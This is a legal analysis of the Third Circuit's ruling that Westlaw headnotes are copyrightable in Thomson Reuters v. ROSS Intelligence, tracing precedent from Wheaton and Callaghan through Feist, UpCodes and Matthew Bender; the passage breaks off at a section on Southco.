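# The Third Circuit's holding that Westlaw headnotes are original and copyrightable

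## Westlaw headnotes, the ROSS dispute and the copyright rules at issue

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a US copyright case about headnotes, the short notes that a legal publisher's editors write and place above a judicial opinion, each stating one point of law from it. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, are original enough for copyright. It rejected the argument that their wording is inseparable from the law they state. It also held that ROSS, a start-up that trained a rival search engine with the help of thousands of those headnotes, had not made fair use of them.

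Judges L. Felipe Restrepo, Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove heard the appeal. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as a case about the future of legal AI. Three days later, Dave Hansen disagreed with the result in an article for the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes wide access to authors' work. His *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. Under that rule, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only one way, or very few.

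### How West's editors write a headnote

The young United States had few official publishers of court decisions, and private firms such as West Publishing, now part of Thomson Reuters, filled the gap. Anyone may copy the opinions, so West has to offer customers something more. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) compares the bare opinions to a haystack and the editorial material to the means of finding the needle. According to ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*, that material includes more than 28 million headnotes covering 14 million opinions.

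A headnote states either a rule in the abstract or the result the rule requires on the facts of the case, without the court's reasoning. Editors follow written guidelines, which Montgomery-Reeves summarises. Headnotes must be clear and concise, include only the facts essential to the holding or legal contention, and stay within 800 characters (about 130 words) where possible. Because accuracy matters most, they should generally "follow the court's language". But each headnote must also make sense to a reader who does not have the opinion, and a sentence taken from the middle of a judge's argument is often unclear on its own. The editor may then have to add a subject, a party or some procedural history from earlier in the opinion.

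The editor also links the headnote to the passage it is based on. Westlaw displays the headnotes above the opinion, and clicking one takes the user to that passage. Finally, the editor files the headnote under a Key Number, an entry in West's index of legal topics, so that a lawyer who finds one useful headnote can find others on the same point from other cases. The link and the Key Number mattered as much to ROSS's contractors as the wording did.

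Both sides drew on this routine. In sworn declarations, Laurie Oliver, who manages the editing of US cases at Thomson Reuters, described it as a series of choices about which cases to analyse, how many headnotes to write for each, which points to include and which passage to link. ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025) stresses the instruction to follow the court's language, and uses it to argue that West trains its editors to keep their own judgment out and to depart from the judge's words only to make them clearer. The two accounts are compatible, because an editor can have wide freedom in choosing a sentence but very little in wording the headnote.

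The headnotes in the case are under seal, so the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, made one up to show what he was comparing. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), he based it on a sentence from *Feist*, the Supreme Court's 1991 decision on originality. The Supreme Court wrote that "original" means "only that the work was independently created by the author", contrasted this in brackets with copying from other works, and added that the work must possess "at least some minimal degree of creativity". Bibas's headnote drops "only", "by the author", "at least" and the whole bracket, changes "possesses" to "has", and otherwise stays close to the original. Much of the litigation has been about whether an edit like this is trivial or a neat piece of condensation.

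### How ROSS came to use the headnotes

ROSS grew out of a student contest that IBM invited the University of Toronto to enter in 2014. Teams applied Watson, IBM's question-answering computer system, to a problem in an industry of their choice. Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio chose legal research, then founded the company to build a search engine that would answer plain-English questions with passages from judicial opinions.

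The engine was not generative, meaning it composed no text of its own. It held about ten million opinions, which ROSS had bought. When a user typed a question, an ordinary keyword search selected candidate passages, and a machine-learning model then ranked them by how well they answered the question. The user saw a list of quotations from judges.

The hard part was building the ranking model. Keyword matching alone cannot distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", an example from ROSS's brief, and a model learns to do better only from examples. ROSS needed thousands of legal questions, each paired with passages that someone had already marked as good or bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

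ROSS turned instead to LegalEase Solutions, a firm that does legal work on contract, and paid it $1,000,000 for about 25,000 memoranda, which the parties call the Bulk Memos. Each memo posed one legal question and followed it with four to six passages from judicial opinions. The drafters labelled every passage "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". Each memo had to contain at least one passage with each label, because training the model required wrong answers as well as right ones.

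LegalEase and its subcontractor, Morae Global, needed 25,000 questions, and Westlaw had millions of points of law already sorted by subject. Under the drafting instructions, parts of which Thomson Reuters reproduced in its brief, the drafter opened a topic in the Key Number index, counted the headnotes under it, then picked one and turned its statement into a question. One heading within the law of forgery had 293 headnotes, enough for 293 memos. In the guide's own example, a headnote states that under Nevada law a court may infer the abandonment of property from "acts done", and the memo's question asks whether abandonment of property under Nevada law may be inferred from acts done. Bibas noted that the guide also told the lawyers not simply to copy and paste headnotes into their questions, but the Nevada question changes little beyond the order of the words.

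The answers often came from Westlaw too. By the court's account, the passages marked "great" were most often those that West's editors had linked to the headnote. A single headnote could therefore supply both the question and, through its link, the model answer. The answer's text was free to copy because a judge wrote it, but West's editors had paired it with the headnote. Thomson Reuters complained about the copying of these pairings as well, although the appeal decided only the dispute over the headnotes' wording.

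ROSS then converted the memos into numbers. Its software removed common words such as "is" and "of", reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, and calculated 27 measures of how each question related to each passage. ROSS trained its ranking model on those measures and the drafters' labels. Its counsel told Bibas that the company had used 80 percent of the memos for training and 20 percent to check the results. According to ROSS Intelligence, the finished model kept none of the memos' text. The law professor Dennis Crouch points out in *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* that users never saw the headnotes, which entered the system only as training inputs. That fact matters in the argument over fair use but has little bearing on whether the headnotes deserve copyright, which depends on what West's editors did.

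ROSS maintains that it learned only later where the questions had come from. On appeal, it did not dispute that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied Westlaw headnotes, or that the law should treat their acts as ROSS's own. The transcript of the hearing on 11 June 2026, the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), shows Montgomery-Reeves asking ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, whether the company could have taken the same opinions and written its own questions. Davies agreed that it could. His answer weakens any suggestion that West's copyright kept ROSS from using the law itself. But, as Davies went on to argue, it does not settle whether the headnotes contain anything original, and he told the judges that West's editors had merely copied the courts' work.

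### The lawsuit and the appeal

Thomson Reuters and West sued ROSS in the federal court in Delaware on 6 May 2020. They alleged copyright infringement and interference with contract, a state-law claim that is not part of the appeal. ROSS shut its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), which carries a report by Reuters, the news agency that Thomson Reuters owns. Thomson Reuters disputes that explanation. Its brief cites testimony from ROSS's executives and an investor, but the public version redacts it, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

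The case reached the appeal court after summary judgment, a decision without trial. A judge may grant summary judgment only where no material fact is in real dispute, and must read the evidence in favour of the side that opposes the motion. Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the trial court, at first left the main copyright questions to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes.

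A losing party must normally wait for the whole case to end before it appeals, but an interlocutory appeal takes chosen legal questions to the higher court while the case is still open below. The statute requires that the order involve a controlling question of law, that there be substantial ground for a difference of opinion about it, and that an early answer be likely to bring the case closer to its end. ROSS had an unusually good argument on the second condition, since the same judge had answered the question both ways. In April 2025 Bibas said that he remained confident in his later ruling but sent two questions to the Third Circuit: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. ROSS never contested the Key Number System's originality in its appeal briefs, which left only the headnotes for the first question.

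### The copyright rules

United States copyright protects only original works. To be original, a work must be the author's own rather than copied from someone else, and it must show at least minimal creativity. It need not be novel, and the effort spent on it does not make it original. Davies did not deny at the hearing that this threshold is low, but he argued that a headnote still falls below it.

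Even an original work has unprotected parts, because copyright covers how an author expresses an idea, fact or rule, not the idea, fact or rule itself. A historian who discovers the date of a battle may stop others from copying her paragraphs about it, but anyone may repeat the date. Similarly, no publisher can own the proposition that Nevada courts may infer abandonment from conduct, but at most a particular wording of it.

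The merger doctrine covers cases where an idea and its expression are hard to separate. If an idea can be expressed in only one or a very few ways, a copyright in the words would amount to a copyright in the idea, so the law does not protect the words. Short statements of technical content are the most likely to fall under the doctrine, because brevity and precision both limit the possible wordings.

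Under a separate rule, the government edicts doctrine, judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write in their official duties. Thomson Reuters accepts this, and its registrations disclaim any right in the work of federal officials, but the parties disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. ROSS invoked the Supreme Court's statement that "no one can own the law" and argued that a publisher cannot acquire through a headnote a copyright that the judge could not have given it. The American National Standards Institute (2025), which coordinates private technical standards, responded in an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party seeking to advise the court) that the doctrine does not apply to works by private authors. Both positions are hard to apply to the typical headnote, in which a private editor has reworked a judge's sentence.

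Fair use is a defence that permits some copying of protected work without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. Courts consider the defence only after finding that the copied material is protected, so ROSS would not have needed it for these headnotes if it had won on originality.

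### Two separate questions about a headnote

The dispute over copyrightability involves two questions, which the parties often conflate in their arguments. One is whether a headnote shows enough creativity. To decide this, a court looks at what the editor contributed by choosing one point over others in the opinion, cutting text and rephrasing it. On this question, ROSS relied on the guidelines, and Thomson Reuters relied on the decisions that the guidelines leave open.

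The other question is whether the headnote's wording can be separated from the law it states, which depends on what else the editor could have written. The rule in Bibas's invented headnote can be worded in more than one way. Another editor might have written, "A work is original if its author made it without copying and used a little creativity." ROSS replied, in general terms, that an accurate statement of a holding can hardly avoid using many of the same words, and any version of this rule does need some word for independence and some word for creativity. Thomson Reuters answered that different editors write different headnotes for the same case, and that its competitor Lexis also writes different ones.

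A headnote could be original but unprotected because of merger, or clear merger but lack originality. If an editor copies out a judge's long and colourful sentence, there may be dozens of other ways to make the same point, so merger is no obstacle. But the words are the judge's, and the editor's only claim to originality is having picked them. If an editor instead condenses three rambling pages into one exact line, that takes skill and judgment. Yet if the rule is so narrow that every competent lawyer would write nearly the same line, merger could still leave it unprotected.

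Much then depends on how a court defines the "idea." If it is the rule of law, the editor may have few ways to express it. If it is the editor's view of which point in a long opinion deserves a note, many more headnotes are possible, because another editor could have chosen a different point.

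## Who can own text about the law: Wheaton to UpCodes

American courts first had to decide in 1834 who owns the text published around a judicial opinion, and within a few decades they faced disputes over headnotes much like West's. The Supreme Court's answer depended on who wrote the text. Anyone may copy a headnote written by a judge, but one written by a court's reporter, the person who prepares its decisions for publication, can belong to the reporter or to a publisher who buys his rights. ROSS and Thomson Reuters both relied on these cases, which settle less about West's headnotes than either company suggested.

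### Three disputes over court reports

Henry Wheaton was the Supreme Court's reporter and published twelve volumes of its decisions between 1816 and 1827, for most of that time on a salary of $1,000 a year. His successor, Richard Peters, published a series called *Condensed Reports*. The owners of Wheaton's copyrights sued, alleging that one volume of the series contained every case in Wheaton's first volume.

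In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the only copyright in a published book was the one Congress had granted. Wheaton could claim it only if he had met the formal requirements, which included printing a notice in a newspaper and delivering a copy of the book to the Secretary of State. The Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had. The justices also agreed unanimously that no reporter could have a copyright in the Court's written opinions, and that the judges could not give him one. Justice Samuel Blatchford recounted the outcome in the Court's *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888).

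Nobody ruled on Wheaton's own notes. Peters wrote in a footnote to his report of the case that he had heard the Court never considered whether an official reporter's work could have copyright. As the defendant, he had a reason to prefer that account. Justice Joseph Story, who had sat on the case, recalled in 1839 that the judges had not doubted Wheaton's right to his marginal notes. Blatchford sided with Story, reasoning that a jury trial about formalities would have been pointless if the volumes contained nothing Wheaton could own.

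In *Banks v. Manchester*, decided on 19 November 1888, the U.S. Supreme Court considered headnotes written by judges. An Ohio statute required the reporter of the state's supreme court to secure a copyright in each volume for the state's use. Ohio also gave a printing contractor the exclusive right to publish the reports for two years, to the extent the state could grant that right, and the contractor transferred it to Banks & Brothers of New York. When G. L. Manchester printed two Ohio decisions with their headnotes in his *American Law Journal*, the firm sued him. Manchester answered that in Ohio the judge who wrote the opinion also wrote the headnote and the statement of the case, and that the reporter, E. L. DeWitt, had no part in any of them. The case was decided on the complaint and answer alone, so under the procedure of the time the Court had to accept Manchester's account as true.

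That fact decided the case, because DeWitt had written nothing that Manchester copied and so had no copyright to take out for Ohio. The judges had no copyright either. Blatchford, who wrote this opinion too, reasoned that the public pays judges a salary and that their work is the "authentic exposition and interpretation of the law", which binds every citizen and which anyone may therefore publish. He expressly included the headnotes that judges write in their official capacity.

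Four weeks later, in *Callaghan*, Blatchford and his colleagues reached the opposite result for a reporter's headnotes. Norman L. Freeman, the official reporter of the Illinois Supreme Court, had written the headnotes, indexes and some statements of facts in volumes 32 to 46 of the *Illinois Reports*. The publisher E. B. Myers had bought Freeman's rights, jointly with a business partner for the earlier volumes. Callaghan & Co. then published a rival edition. Its editors testified that they had worked independently, but the courts did not believe them. Almost all the page numbers matched, some sentences were identical, and the new edition repeated Freeman's mistakes.

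Callaghan & Co. also argued that law reports were public property, and that a sworn public officer could not own what he wrote as part of his job. Blatchford agreed that no one could own the opinions. But he found no public policy that barred a reporter from owning "the result of his intellectual labor" unless a statute took the right away, and Illinois had no such statute. It did not matter whether the state paid Freeman a salary. Myers won on every volume except 32, whose copyright failed because its publisher deposited the book about two weeks late.

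Under the two decisions of 1888, a reporter could own his notes on a case, but a judge who wrote the same kind of notes could not. The difference comes from the Ohio judges' power to declare the law, which Freeman lacked. Public employment does not explain it, since Freeman also held public office.

### What Callaghan left open about headnotes

Thomson Reuters argues in its *Appellee's Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) that the Supreme Court considered in *Callaghan* whether headnotes were the "proper subject of copyright" and concluded that they were. The first page it cites for this contains only Blatchford's summary of the lower court's ruling. The second page is better support, because there Blatchford, speaking for the Court, lists headnotes among the parts of a reporter's work that copyright may cover.

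The issue before the Court was whether a reporter could be an author. Blatchford began his answer by stating, in one sentence and without an example, that everything in the volumes except the opinions was Freeman's work and took intellectual labour. He did not examine a headnote on either page, compare one with the opinion below it, or ask how far Freeman had moved from the judge's words.

The defendants had hardly pressed Blatchford to examine whether the headnotes were original. In the trial court they alleged that Freeman had prepared "but a small amount of original matter". On appeal, their lawyer argued that the page numbers, the order of the cases and the division into volumes were unoriginal. His main point about the headnotes was that his clients' editors had written their own. Blatchford nevertheless listed page numbering among the things a reporter could own, and later in the same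 opinion he quoted the trial judge, Thomas Drummond, who had called the arrangement and paging "a labor inconsiderable in itself". A court testing each item for creativity would have had to reconcile the two statements.

Drummond also made the only remark in the case that bears directly on whether headnotes are creative. He wrote that anyone who has tried writing headnotes knows that two equally good and careful lawyers, working separately, will write different ones for the same opinion. He was explaining why he thought the defendants had copied, since a close resemblance is suspicious if independent headnotes normally differ. The remark still helps Thomson Reuters because it implies that the opinion does not dictate the headnote. But Drummond was speaking of headnotes in general, and he did not rate Freeman's contribution highly. In his U.S. Circuit Court ruling on the later volumes, *Myers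 v. Callaghan*, he found the two editions hard to compare because there was "so little which can be called the work of the reporter".

In *Callaghan*, the Court therefore assumed that Freeman's headnotes were original and decided that he could own them if they were. The American National Standards Institute went further in its amicus brief for Thomson Reuters, writing that the case had "definitively answered" whether headnotes by anyone other than a judge are copyrightable. That is right about headnotes as a class but too strong for every headnote, since *Callaghan* offers no way to tell whether a particular one, perhaps three words different from the judge's sentence, contains enough of the editor's own work.

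### Georgia's annotations and the 2020 remark on headnotes

The Supreme Court returned to these cases in 2020, in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*. Georgia publishes an official edition of its statutes with annotations, which include summaries of court decisions that apply each section. Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts legal materials online, posted the whole edition for free. The state accepted that anyone could copy the statutes but sued over the annotations.

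A division of LexisNexis, a private company, had drafted the annotations under contract for a state commission, and Georgia claimed the copyright on that basis. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) explains that a majority of the commission's members had to be state legislators, and that the commission submitted the annotations to the legislature for approval. The trial court ruled for the state, but the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed. The Supreme Court agreed with the Eleventh Circuit by five votes to four. Ronald Mann's *Sharply divided bench rejects Georgia's copyright in annotations of Georgia statutes* reports that the majority held that the edicts doctrine covers annotations prepared for the legislature as well as opinions and statutes.

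Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, concluded from the nineteenth-century cases that the doctrine applies when a judge or legislator creates a work as part of their official duties. He rejected a test based on whether a text has the force of law. Georgia lost because its annotations, though they lacked the force of law, came from an arm of the legislature doing legislative work.

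In dissent, Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito objected to the majority's "uncritical extrapolation" from the earlier decisions, according to Courthouse News. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, would have let Georgia keep its copyright because, in her view, annotations help researchers and are not part of lawmaking. She focused on what kind of text an annotation is, while the majority focused on who was responsible for it.

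Roberts also explained why the Court had upheld the copyright in *Callaghan*. The reporter's headnotes had "mirrored the judge-made materials" in *Banks*, he wrote, but a reporter "had no authority to speak with the force of law". The American National Standards Institute relied on this passage in the ROSS appeal as a recent endorsement of copyright in headnotes.

The passage was dictum, meaning that it was not necessary to the decision and does not bind later courts as a holding does. The annotations came from a legislative body, so Georgia would have lost whether or not a court reporter can own a headnote. But Roberts used the contrast between *Banks* and *Callaghan* to show that his rule depended on the author and not the type of text, and lower courts seldom disregard that kind of explanation from the Supreme Court. Even a court that gave the remark full weight would still have to decide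 whether West's headnotes are copyrightable, because Roberts was describing who may claim a copyright and did not discuss how much an editor must add to the judge's words.

### UpCodes: private standards that became law

The Georgia commission was a public body that commented on the law. An author-based rule is harder to apply in the reverse case, where a legislature enacts a private text as law. The Third Circuit faced such a case in April 2026.

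ASTM International is a nonprofit that writes technical standards for industry and earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling them. Ten of its standards deal with steel and aluminium in construction. The International Building Code, itself a private publication, requires builders to follow them, and Philadelphia and other places have adopted that code as law. A Philadelphia builder can thus break the law by ignoring a document that isn't in the city's code. UpCodes, a start-up with a searchable library of building codes, posted all ten standards in full, free to anyone who opened an account, and charged for extra tools. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case went on. The trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.*

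It did so on the ground of fair use. The court reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell engineers the best current practice, while UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is. As evidence of that purpose, the court noted that ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the building code adopted them, but UpCodes kept showing the old versions because those were the ones that bound builders. UpCodes also had no other way to show builders the law, which gave it what the court called a "particularly compelling independent justification" for copying.

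The court also accepted UpCodes's copying of explanatory notes and appendices as well as the mandatory text. It gave the example of the standard for steel pipe piles. Under the mandatory part, a pile's wall may be no more than 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness. Builders look up the minimum for a given pile in a table in the appendix, which is officially non-mandatory. The evidence about the market for ASTM's standards was mixed. Because the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, it concluded only that UpCodes would probably succeed with its defence.

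The Third Circuit did not decide whether ASTM still owned the standards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a digital-rights group, had argued in the trial court that the edicts doctrine forbids copyright restrictions on the law, and that no one can enforce a copyright in a standard once a legislature has adopted it. The trial judge found that ASTM could show the basic elements of infringement, including a valid copyright. The Third Circuit went straight on to the fair use defence, saying in a footnote that fair use settled the appeal and it would not consider UpCodes' other grounds.

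Two trial courts elsewhere had already ruled on ownership, in suits that other standards bodies brought against UpCodes. Both rejected the edicts argument, as the American National Standards Institute told the Third Circuit. The Missouri court held in 2023 that the doctrine did not apply because the plaintiff was a private body with no authority to make or interpret the law. That follows from Roberts's test, but the awkward result is that the government can make a text binding on everyone without making it free to copy. The Third Circuit avoided that result by relying on fair use, and did not decide whether the doctrine requires it.

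### The edicts argument in the ROSS appeal

ROSS needed the edicts cases to apply to a private publisher, and it framed the issue to the court in a way that made this seem natural. The *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, gives ROSS's first question as "Is a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding copyrightable?" That wording barely acknowledges the editor's work. The underlying argument, that West cannot get from a judge's words a copyright the judge never had, resembles the closing sentence of *Wheaton*.

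*Banks* gives ROSS some help, but only for headnotes that repeat the opinion. DeWitt lost because he had written nothing that Manchester copied, and an editor who copies a judge's sentence has not written it either. In its opening brief, quoted by Law360, ROSS objected that, on the trial judge's reasoning, a sentence no one can own inside an opinion becomes ownable once an editor isolates it. *Banks* helps much less once the editor rewrites the sentence, because the new wording has a private author, and both *Callaghan* and the Georgia test allow such an author to claim copyright. ROSS answered that the law constrains a headnote's text and that West's copyright would amount to a monopoly over the law. Neither argument is about who wrote the headnote, and both fit better under the merger doctrine.

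The American National Standards Institute and six standards organisations replied in November 2025 that ROSS had misread *Banks* and omitted the part of *Callaghan* that hurt its argument. They objected that ROSS's brief gave *Callaghan* a single sentence, which mentioned a reporter's "explanatory materials" without saying that these included headnotes. That criticism was fair, but their warning that ROSS's rule would strip protection from discussions of the law in general was less convincing. A treatise contains many pages of its author's own prose, while ROSS was attacking short restatements of holdings.

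The standards bodies had more at stake than headnotes because governments often adopt their work into law. The bodies argued that a private author keeps its copyright even in a text that has the force of law. Thomson Reuters did not need such a broad rule, because a headnote binds nobody. ASTM was one of the six bodies, and its own dispute with UpCodes was still before the Third Circuit. Public.Resource.Org, the winner in the Georgia case, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) and several library groups in a brief supporting ROSS.

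### Two readings of UpCodes

The UpCodes ruling came out on 7 April 2026, two months before the hearing in the ROSS appeal. ROSS wrote to the court about it the next day (Ritti, *With ROSS, Westlaw hearing on the horizon, fair use ruling draws attention*, 2026). Thomson Reuters responded on 16 April, arguing that the ruling supported its own side (*Response to ROSS's Fed. R. App. P.28(j) Letter*, 2026). On 27 April the court ordered both companies to explain in no more than seven pages what effect, if any, the decision had on the appeal, and they filed their responses on 11 May.

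In its *Supplemental Brief for Defendant-Appellant* (2026), ROSS Intelligence called its appeal a "straightforward case" under the new ruling and asked the judges to reverse at once. ROSS said that in both cases an industry leader sells subscriptions to copyrighted material about the law, and a start-up uses the material without a licence and offers some of its service free. It added that its claim was better than UpCodes's, because UpCodes showed users the copied standards and ROSS showed them only judicial opinions.

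The comparison relies on ROSS's loose description of what both start-ups had copied as "legal standards". The phrase fits ASTM's standards, because a city had made them law, but no legislature has adopted West's headnotes. ROSS also told the judges that the UpCodes decision placed "explanatory" and "non-binding" legal materials at the edge of what copyright protects. The Third Circuit never said that. ROSS combined two separate passages and applied the result to headnotes. The passage about the edge of copyright referred to standards that had become law. The words "explanatory" and "non-binding" come from a later passage on why UpCodes could copy each standard whole. There, the court took "non-binding" from Roberts's warning in the Georgia case that the label understated the annotations' practical importance.

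Thomson Reuters answered that UpCodes had copied the law and ROSS had not. UpCodes could not show people the binding standards without reproducing them, whereas ROSS already had the judicial opinions, and its own expert admitted that it could have developed its training material without Westlaw. This is the stronger reading, because the UpCodes decision relied heavily on the need to copy. Thomson Reuters also stressed that headnotes lack the "legal force" of an adopted standard. It raised this point under fair use, where the nature of the copied work matters. The point would not matter under the Georgia test, since Georgia's annotations also lacked legal force and were still free to copy.

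In LawNext's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026), Bob Ambrogi attributed the conflicting readings partly to ambiguity about how far the ruling reaches on fair use. The footnote left the two sides nothing to dispute about ownership, and neither brief claimed that the court had decided who may own text about the law. The closest ROSS came was to describe headnotes as sentences that West takes from public opinions and puts behind a paywall.

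The edicts argument came up again at the hearing on 11 June, but only briefly. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report that Davies warned against removing portions of the law from the public domain. Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, replied that the Supreme Court has long distinguished between the law and what people write about it. *Callaghan* supports her on that point. She also argued more narrowly that the headnotes covered by the trial judge's ruling all differed from the opinions, and that ROSS's own expert had conceded they were not verbatim copies. ROSS still offered one example as a "straight copy", and Judge Bove replied that even there the editor had used discretion.

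## How much creativity is enough: Feist, Matthew Bender and Southco

The nineteenth-century cases settled who may own a headnote, but not how much of it the owner must have written. The Supreme Court addressed that question in 1991 in *Feist*, a dispute over a Kansas telephone book. Lower courts have since applied the *Feist* test to borderline works, and two of their decisions were useful to ROSS. West itself lost one of them, *Matthew Bender*, in New York. The other, *Southco*, came from the full Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the three-judge panels that hear most of its appeals.

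### Feist and the telephone listings

Rural Telephone Service Company provided telephone service in part of north-west Kansas, and state regulations required it to publish a directory every year. Its white pages listed subscribers alphabetically, with their towns and numbers. Feist Publications produced a larger directory covering eleven service areas and offered to pay each area's telephone company for its listings. Only Rural refused, so Feist took Rural's listings without permission. Feist's staff checked 4,935 of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 entries in the 1983 directory were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious entries that Rural had included to detect copying.

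In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the Supreme Court reversed two lower courts that had ruled for Rural. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for eight of the nine justices, traced both parts of the originality test, independent creation and minimal creativity, to the Constitution, which allows Congress to protect the "Writings" of "Authors". Two poets who independently wrote the same poem would each have a copyright. For creativity, "even a slight amount will suffice", and most works meet the requirement easily.

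For decades some courts had ignored even this low requirement and protected directories to reward the work of compiling them, a theory known as "sweat of the brow". Under a 1922 ruling that O'Connor quoted, a man who walks through a town writing down residents' names and addresses becomes the author of what he collects, and a rival has to gather the same information independently. Rural had wanted Feist to do much the same, by going door to door or running a telephone survey. O'Connor rejected the theory because it gave the collector ownership of the facts. She reasoned that facts have no author, because a census taker discovers a town's population rather than creating it. West therefore cannot base a copyright on how hard its editors work. Judge Bove says as much in the Third Circuit transcript when he tells Davies he is "not talking about sweat of the brow".

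No one can own a fact, but a compiler may choose and arrange facts in an original way. Rural had not done so. It printed the most basic information about everyone who applied for service, and O'Connor noted that state law may have dictated even that. She called alphabetical order in a telephone book "practically inevitable". She accepted that Rural had made a selection "of a sort", but a selection or arrangement is not original if it is "so mechanical or routine as to require no creativity whatsoever". West later lost in New York because its choices were routine, and the Third Circuit ruled against a screw manufacturer whose part numbers were mechanical.

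A headnote differs from a telephone listing because an editor has to put it into words. O'Connor briefly discussed this kind of writing in Feist, using President Ford's autobiography as her example. Others could repeat the history in it, but Ford could stop them from copying his descriptions of public figures. So even if a court's holding counts as a fact, an editor may own a new way of wording it. The example is less useful when a headnote uses the judge's words, because an editor can own only what he or she adds to existing material.

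### Thin copyright

O'Connor described the copyright in a collection of facts as "thin". A competitor may take every fact, provided the new work does not repeat the original selection and arrangement. Samuelson argues in *Functional Compilations* (2016) that protection should be equally narrow for compilations shaped by a practical purpose, so that only exact or near-exact copying infringes. She cites cases in which defendants were not liable because their wording differed enough from the original.

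A thin copyright in a headnote would let a rival read it, learn the point of law and write a different note. It would also let anyone quote the opinion, even if the quotation matched the headnote almost word for word, because taking words from the opinion is not copying from West. This weakens Davies's warning at the hearing that West could use trivial changes to take opinions away from the public. It helps ROSS less, because its contractors worked from the headnotes. ROSS also argued that these headnotes had no copyright at all, and thinness only limits what an existing copyright covers.

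### Matthew Bender: West's additions to case reports

HyperLaw, a small publisher, sold federal court opinions on CD-ROM. Its collection had gaps, especially among older cases, and it planned to copy the missing opinions from West's volumes. Its president estimated that it could eventually copy half of the Supreme Court and appeals court decisions West had published. HyperLaw asked a New York court to declare that it could copy the opinions once it removed West's syllabuses (summaries of whole opinions), headnotes and Key Numbers.

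West's headnotes were not in dispute in *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co* (1998). Judge Dennis Jacobs of the Second Circuit noted that HyperLaw did not propose to copy any of them, so he had no reason to decide whether they were original. He listed them among West's "independently composed features", separately from the information that West added to the opinions. The label suggests that he saw headnotes as a different kind of work.

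West claimed to have been creative in four kinds of changes to the opinions:

- It set out the parties, court and dates in a standard form, shortening long names and changing "filed" to "decided".
- It listed the lawyers with their cities and, for appeals court cases, their firms.
- It recorded what happened afterwards, such as an amendment to the opinion or a refusal to rehear the case.
- It revised the citations, adding references to other series of law reports and replacing references to sources that lawyers could not easily find.

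Jacobs and one colleague upheld the trial judge's finding that none of this was creative enough. Jacobs wrote that creativity in selection depends on how many options there are, how much outside constraints limit them, and whether earlier use has made a choice ordinary. He contrasted West's changes with a chart of nine statistics about baseball pitchers, whose compiler had scores of statistics to choose from and thousands of possible combinations. West's editors usually had two or three realistic options, such as reporting a refusal to rehear a case in a line at the top of the opinion or in a table. Lawyers also expected certain information, and a standard citation manual told them which law reports to cite.

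Jacobs found the citations the closest question. West had given its editors sixteen written instructions for altering them, and he thought most of these obvious. The exception was a list of 300 cases so famous that editors could leave a short reference to them unchanged. He wrote in a footnote that deciding which cases an ordinary lawyer would recognise was "undeniably creative", and that the list itself could be copyrighted. HyperLaw still won on that point because West had not shown how often the list affected the opinions HyperLaw wanted. The creativity also belonged to whoever drew up the list, since an editor who checked a case against it was only following an instruction.

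Near the end, in the passage most useful to ROSS, Jacobs wrote that an editor who prepares opinions for legal research must above all be faithful to the original, "so that the creative is the enemy of the true". That closely matches West's instruction that a headnote should generally follow the court's language. But Jacobs was discussing people who added information to an opinion and had to leave its substance intact, while a headnote editor has to write a separate, much shorter text. He also wrote that an editor who aims at accuracy can still be creative, and gave the example of a scholar who reconstructs the missing parts of a Dead Sea Scroll. One of the works he considered creative enough was a medical text whose author had, among other changes, selected and condensed source material, and condensing is a large part of a headnote editor's work.

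The decision has less force against West than its result suggests. Jacobs reviewed the trial judge's findings only for clear error, so he did not have to decide whether the additions were creative. Judge Robert Sweet, who dissented, would have reviewed the question afresh and ruled for West. He reasoned that West must have put some thought into the additions, because courts publish the same opinions without many of them. He also objected that the majority had examined each change separately instead of considering the edited report as a whole. Jacobs thought that even taken together, the changes were only a collection of obvious ones. The same disagreement can arise over a headnote. Cutting an adverb is trivial, but an editor who makes several cuts and joins what is left may have written a noticeably different sentence.

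### Southco: part numbers dictated by a system

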